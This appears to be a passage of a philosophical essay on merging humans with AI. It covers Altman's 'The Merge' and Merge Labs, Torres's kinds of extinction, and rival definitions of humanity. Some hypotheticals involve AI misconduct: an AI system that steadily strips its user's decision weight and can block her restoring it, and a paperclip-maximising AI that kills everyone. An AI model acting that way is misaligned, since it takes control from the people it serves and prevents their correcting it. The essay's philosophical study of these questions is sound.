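Narrative theories come closer to accounting for the loss. Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, lists them among the newer alternatives to the psychological and biological views. On these theories, people partly make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as a story. Turner and Schneider worry that a device that wrote the story for its user could weaken this process. If Nadia's system explained her life to her as well as running it, she might be less of a person on a narrative view. But she could also write her own honest story about a life in which she decided almost nothing, as a lifelong prisoner might, and she would still lack influence.

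A relevant agent could also remain after the original person has died. If survival requires the original brain, Dave is dead once the surgeons have replaced all of it and thrown the old neurons away. The man with the artificial brain would still make choices that changed what happened, but he would not be Dave.

Nadia could also lose her influence as gradually as Dave lost his neurons. Suppose her system starts by doing whatever she decides, then gives her decisions one percentage point less weight each month. She might have good reason to agree to each reduction, because the results might keep improving, as they did for the machine that was most accurate when it ignored its user. After 100 months her decisions would have no weight, though none of her neurons had been replaced. She would still have a veto, and therefore some influence, as long as she could restore the earlier setting. She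 would lose that too if the system could block the change, or if she no longer understood her affairs well enough to know when to make it.

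## Sam Altman's proposal to merge and the survival of humanity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks that humanity's best hope is probably to merge with AI collectively. He made the case in *The Merge*, a short essay from 2017. In January 2026, he and five co-founders announced a company, Merge Labs, to work on the technology.

### Two species or one team

Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He expected it to be gradual and thought it had already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He did not tie it to a particular device. He wrote that people could put electrodes in their brains or all "become really close friends with a chatbot".

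His reasoning starts from the claim that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. Humans and the AI will then be like two species that both want to dominate the planet, and since only one can, they will come into conflict. Altman therefore hopes for "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he suspects, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system.)

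But an AI need not want to dominate anything. Animals compete because evolution favoured those that did, whereas an AI's goals depend on how engineers build and train it. If engineers can make an AI that is content to help people, nobody has to merge with it to avoid a conflict. If they can't, merging some people with some AI systems would leave other systems free to compete with the merged team. Altman's best case is attractive because its members care about each other, which a physical connection doesn't guarantee.

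Merging might still help if it made the AI depend on its human part, because an AI that harmed people would then harm itself. But this protection would last only as long as the AI needed people, and the history of chess suggests that might not be long.

The essay's own examples are discouraging too. Altman admitted having "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do", and said he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. If this is how a merge begins, closer ties to machines can leave people with less say over their own lives.

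Altman has also described quite different outcomes. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was to upload our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. He has signed up with Nectome, a company that planned to preserve customers' brains for uploading. In May 2026, however, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". Whether humanity would survive the merge depends heavily on which version people chose, because uploading does away with the body while a chatbot friend leaves it as it was.

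### Merge Labs

Merge Labs started with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain-Computer Interfaces and Human-AI Interaction* reports that a source told TechCrunch that OpenAI invested the most and that the deal valued the company at $850 million. Altman takes part in a personal capacity. Three of the other founders are neural interface researchers, and two are executives at another of Altman's companies.

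Unlike Neuralink, Merge Labs hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue and connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". It would send and receive information by methods that reach deep into the brain, such as ultrasound. Researchers can already use ultrasound to track changes in the brain's blood flow, but these lag behind neural activity by a second or more. Molecules that responded directly to neurons might be faster, though someone would have to deliver them safely to the right place. Observer mentions that the company was hiring immunology experts, perhaps because the body may attack foreign molecules. Merge Labs thinks of the work "in decades rather than years".

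OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Merge Labs aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Ability and agency can conflict, as they did for the man whose machine was most accurate when it ignored his input. OpenAI expects AI software to infer what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". It is tempting to let the software guess when signals are this poor, so Merge Labs would need to test how much control users have over its devices as well as how accurate the devices are.

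OpenAI will contribute AI models for the research as well as money. If it also supplied the AI that users connected to, there would be no independent party between them and Altman's companies, just as there is none between Neuralink's participant and Musk's companies. The pressure to merge is another problem for agency. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

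### Three kinds of extinction

If Merge Labs succeeded so well that everyone eventually merged, whether humanity had survived would depend partly on what "extinction" means. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies extinction, distinguishes three kinds in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023). **Terminal extinction** happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out for good. **Final extinction** happens if our species dies out and leaves no successors. **Normative extinction** happens if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

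The three kinds can occur in different combinations:

| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No, as there are no successors |
| Everyone's descendants become happy posthumans | Yes | No | No |
| An AI that only wants to make paperclips kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some people upload their minds and the rest go on having children | No | No | No |

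In the paperclip case, our species would be gone, but the AI that killed it would be its successor. Torres argues that many people who warn about extinction from AI care only about final and normative extinction, and would be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear if something better took its place.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would prevent all future lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would live over the next ten million years if the population stayed at five billion and each person lived for a century. Anyone who thinks the loss of these lives is the worst thing about extinction may see no reason why they have to be the lives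 of *Homo sapiens*. Computers might also support many more lives than the Earth can.

### Whether merging is extinction under another name

Torres calls such views "pro-extinctionism". In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres accuses Altman and others of hiding what they want by using "humanity" to include whatever posthumans come after us and "extinction" to mean only dying out without successors. They can then say sincerely that humanity must not go extinct while working towards the end of our species. In the 2026 article, Torres discusses Altman's merge and argues that uploaded people would count as a new species because they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories so freely that they might blend into one mind.

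Torres is right that "human" can mean more than *Homo sapiens*. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use it to include any descendants of our species with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Two people could therefore both sign a statement against human extinction even if one wants our species to survive and the other wants such descendants to replace it.

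But merging wouldn't necessarily mean extinction. Biologists generally group organisms into a species by common ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed, as Rueda explains in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*. Someone with a brain implant passes on all three to her children, who are born without implants. So does someone whose best friend is a chatbot. An upload would not be a member of our species, because it has no genome and can't have children, but *Homo sapiens* would end only if everyone uploaded.

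The biological human population could die out without violence. Suppose half of every generation uploaded before having children, and the other half had just enough children to replace themselves. The biological population would halve each time, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Torres expects something worse, writing in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world ruled by posthumans. This prediction about how posthumans would use their power may be correct, but a merge that left people free to refuse would not have to end that way.

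Torres's own moral theory also makes the charge less damning. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres accepts, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On this view, it would not be bad if people freely chose to have no children until our species died out. The slow decline through uploading would not be bad either, as long as nobody was forced into it and those who stayed behind lived full lives. Torres's most important objections are therefore to how people might be treated in the merge, for instance if billionaires uploaded themselves and left everyone else with the damage.

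#### Vilaça's reply

The Brazilian philosopher Murilo Vilaça answered Torres in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026). The reply concerns Torres's article on superintelligence and doesn't discuss merging, but some of its points apply to merging too.

Vilaça objects that Torres lumps very different movements together and attributes the views of some members to all of them. The 2025 article on digital eugenics, for example, groups Altman with Eliezer Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky once said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared for each other and enjoyed life. But Yudkowsky wants to halt the research that Altman's company is racing to complete.

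Vilaça also objects to the word "eugenics", which condemns an opponent before any argument has begun. Torres had applied the phrase "digital eugenics" to a paper Vilaça co-wrote, *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024). The paper holds that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. It supports building robots to carry on what was best in us only if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe us out. Vilaça's complaint seems fair, because wanting to save something of humanity from extinction does not mean favouring extinction.

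The reply does not rebut Torres's point about definitions. Vilaça even lists the different conceptions of what it means to be human among the useful parts of Torres's article.

### What counts as humanity

In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tries to define the word. She thinks three imaginary cases count against the obvious definition, all living members of *Homo sapiens*. In the first, a catastrophe leaves only a man and a woman, who can survive but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship. She thinks humanity is over in all three cases, even though our species still exists.

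For Finneron-Burns, the continuation of humanity requires both human bodies and abilities such as reasoning, making art and living well. She does not treat the abilities as enough because machines might have them too, and she does not want to say that humanity would continue if machines replaced us. She defends the importance of bodies with an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who writes the symphonies, but it can matter to us that our own kind does, because we feel kinship with them.

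Kinship is an uncertain basis for requiring a body. If a woman uploaded her mind, her son might feel much closer to the upload than to a stranger with an ordinary human body. Including flourishing in the definition also has an odd result. If a dictator made everyone miserable for 20 years and then fell, the definition would imply that humanity had ended and come back, though it seems more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible period.

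Nick Bostrom defines humanity much more broadly, as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He thinks that what we have reason to value doesn't depend on membership of a biological species, and that ceasing to be *Homo sapiens* might be very desirable, depending on what we became. He hopes for posthumans who live far longer, think far better and are far happier than we are, and has written that permanently ruling out such a change could be an existential catastrophe.

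Torres points out that an AI that killed everyone would count as humanity under Bostrom's definition, because it would be intelligent and come from Earth. Bostrom could still call this an existential catastrophe, since he uses the term for the permanent and drastic loss of intelligent life's potential as well as for its destruction. But a definition that allows humanity to survive the killing of every human is bound to mislead people who haven't read it.

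The philosopher David Roden draws the line between human and posthuman differently in *Posthuman Life* (2014). He sees humans as part of a large network that includes their institutions, tools and domestic animals. A being that came from this network becomes posthuman when technical change lets it leave and act independently. Intelligence alone is not enough, so a brilliant upload that people kept running for their own purposes would still belong to the human world, while a less intelligent machine that could maintain itself and pursue its own ends elsewhere could be posthuman. Roden also thinks we can't know what posthumans would be like until some exist, so his account doesn't establish whether we should welcome them.

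### Whether we should make way for something better

Some people would welcome a successor to humanity. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in San Francisco in June 2025. Torres reports that Faggella uses the term for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place. Faggella thinks creating one should ultimately be the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence. The successor need not contain anything human, so a merge would be optional for him.

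The philosopher Derek Shiller reaches a similar conclusion. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures might one day use them to live much better lives than ours. If so, he argues, we should have artificial children and bring our own species to an end.

Jon Rueda, a philosopher at the University of Granada, examines whether there could be a duty of this kind. He writes about genetic enhancement, but his reasoning would apply equally to uploads. He starts from Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects. Applied to humanity as a whole, the principle implies that if we are going to have descendants, we should have those with the best lives, and so we should create posthumans if they would live better than humans.

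A utilitarian who adds up well-being might go further and favor replacing people with posthumans even if that meant fewer lives. Suppose the world could support either ten billion people with one unit of well-being each or six billion posthumans with two units each. The posthumans would have twelve billion units in total, compared with ten billion for the people.

Rueda rejects the duty for three reasons:

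- Many people would refuse to take part. Humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, perhaps with one group dominating the other, and the cost of that conflict counts against the plan.
- People and animals alive during the transition would pay for benefits that might never arrive. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.
- We don't know what posthumans would value, so we might sacrifice ourselves to give them a paradise they did not want.

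The objections about conflict and cost are good reasons not to start now, but they would be much weaker if the change became cheap, safe and voluntary. The objection that we don't know what posthumans would value is harder to overcome. Bostrom himself says that we can no more imagine posthuman abilities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. Rueda adds that posthumans might become dissatisfied too and seek their own extinction to make way for something even better. If the duty were real, it would seem to bind them as well, so no generation would be entitled to keep the world for itself.

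The step from Savulescu's principle is also doubtful. A couple may have reason to choose the embryo with the best prospects, but that would not permit them to give away their daughter because a happier child is available. Likewise, the principle could at most guide our choice of whom to create, and would not justify taking land, energy or political power from people who already exist.

### What radical enhancement gives up

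Nicholas Agar, whose argument about post-persons came up under unequal enhancement, opposes radical enhancement because he thinks it would be bad for the people who undergo it. *Humanity's End* (2010) contrasts radical enhancement with moderate enhancement, which brings people to levels within or close to what humans can already reach. In Agar's examples, as Blackford (2021) describes them in *Destiny and Desire*, genetic modification that made someone as good as a top athlete would be moderate. An enhancement that took her far beyond the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt or the 122-year life of Jeanne Calment would be radical.

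Agar's main reason is that the value of an experience can depend on the species of whoever has it. A marathon is worth running partly because 42 kilometres is a long way for a human body. Someone who could cover it in ten minutes without getting tired would lose most of what runners care about. She might have new pleasures that suited her new abilities, and be right to value them. But the person deciding whether to be enhanced has human values, and by those values she would be giving up a great deal.

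She might not regret it afterwards. Blackford points out that radical enhancement would change the values by which people later judged their decision, so their satisfaction with the result would not prove that they had chosen well. He thinks we probably have to decide by our present values, but those already include some openness to change. Many people want children although they know that parenthood will change what they care about. Blackford also cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who asks why we should not "chafe at being confined to the merely human". The desire to understand physics that no human brain can grasp is a human reason to want radical enhancement.

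Blackford recommends proceeding by small steps, but small steps can add up. If each generation improved its memory by only 10%, after 25 generations people would remember nearly 11 times as much as we do (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). Agar could object to the result, since he measures enhancement against what is possible for humans now. But each generation would compare itself with its parents and see only a moderate change.

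### Four kinds of being

Suppose that in the year 2500 only one kind of being is left from the following list:

1. people with brain implants like those of 2026
2. people like Nadia, whose AI systems make nearly all their decisions
3. uploaded minds, which are conscious and far more capable than we are
4. AI systems that never had a human part

The accounts give the following verdicts, some of which extend them to cases their authors did not discuss:

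| Account | Implant users | People like Nadia | Uploads | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | Species survives | Species survives | Terminal extinction | Terminal extinction |
| Finneron-Burns | Humanity survives | Survives if people still reason and flourish | Humanity has ended | Humanity has ended |
| Bostrom | Humanity survives | Survives, but a catastrophe if potential is lost for good | Survives, perhaps for the better | Survives in name, but a catastrophe if what matters is gone |
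| Roden | Human | Human | Posthuman, if they act independently | Posthuman, if they act independently |
| Rueda | Same species | Same species | No duty to make way for them | No duty to make way for them |
| Agar | Little or nothing given up | Depends on whether the AI's abilities count as theirs | Much of value given up | Nobody is enhanced; human experience is gone |
| Faggella | No successor | No successor | Welcome if worthy | Welcome if worthy |

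Nobody in this debate thinks an implant like today's would end humanity. If Merge Labs produced a safer version of Neuralink's implant, even Torres's species test would give no reason to call it a step toward extinction. People disagree most about mind uploading, which Altman has said he would love to undergo.

Torres's three categories don't cover people like Nadia. Their species is alive, so there is no terminal or final extinction. There is no normative extinction either, because that requires successors who lack something important, and here the people themselves have lost it. Finneron-Burns comes closer to describing the loss. She mentions a version of the virus case in which people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and she would say that humanity had ended. But Nadia can still reason well and has only stopped affecting what happens.

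### Disagreements about words and about value

Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is only about words by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree.

In the earlier scenario, people gradually upload themselves over 1,000 years. Nobody forces anyone, the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies peacefully in old age, and billions of happy uploads remain. Bostrom would say that humanity had survived, and Torres that our species had gone extinct. Without the words "humanity" and "extinct", they would agree that no *Homo sapiens* was alive and that the uploads were. Torres would have no grounds to call this future a catastrophe, because nobody had suffered or died early. Neither would Bostrom, though he might be much more enthusiastic about the uploads' lives.

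Suppose a government could reach the same future faster, in 50 years, by taking food and energy from people who refused to upload. Someone who cared above all about the trillions of future lives might accept this if the slower route carried a higher risk of failure. Torres would not, since in Torres's view the suffering of the people alive at the time is what makes extinction bad. This disagreement is about value, so a definition of "humanity" would not settle it.

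Finneron-Burns and Bostrom also disagree about value, and would do so even if they used the word "humanity" in the same way. She holds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct and leave nothing behind. Bostrom thinks it could be enormously better. Her view doesn't imply that the slow decline would be wrong, however. Torres cites an earlier argument of hers that extinction is not wrong if allowing it has no involuntary bad effects on living people. She could therefore think it permissible for everyone to upload, but no better than if humans went extinct and left nothing behind.

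Agar and Bostrom might agree on all the facts and on what every term means, and still disagree about whether a person with human values has good reason to want a life in which those values no longer apply. Roden differs from the others mainly in how he classifies beings, so someone could accept his definition of "posthuman" and still side with either Agar or Faggella.

People like Nadia raise a question of value that arguments about extinction tend to miss. Suppose they are healthy, affectionate and amused, and their AI systems run the world well. They have lost nothing if only well-being matters, but if it also matters that people decide what happens to them, they have lost a great deal without anyone dying. Altman's hope for one team whose members care about each other would be fulfilled, because the AI systems would care about the people, who might well care about them in return. But the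 people would lack the agency that Merge Labs includes in its stated aim.

Some of the disagreement is about a factual question, whether uploads would be conscious. The slow decline looks harmless only if they are. If they are not, the world would have lost everyone who could enjoy it, and even people who would welcome digital successors would call the result normative extinction. The uploads would still report that nothing was wrong. A person who uploads on a false theory of consciousness may lose her life, and if everyone did so, nobody would be left to benefit from discovering the mistake. A lasting population of ordinary humans would guard against that, provided they kept enough land, energy and political power to refuse the merge for as long as they liked.
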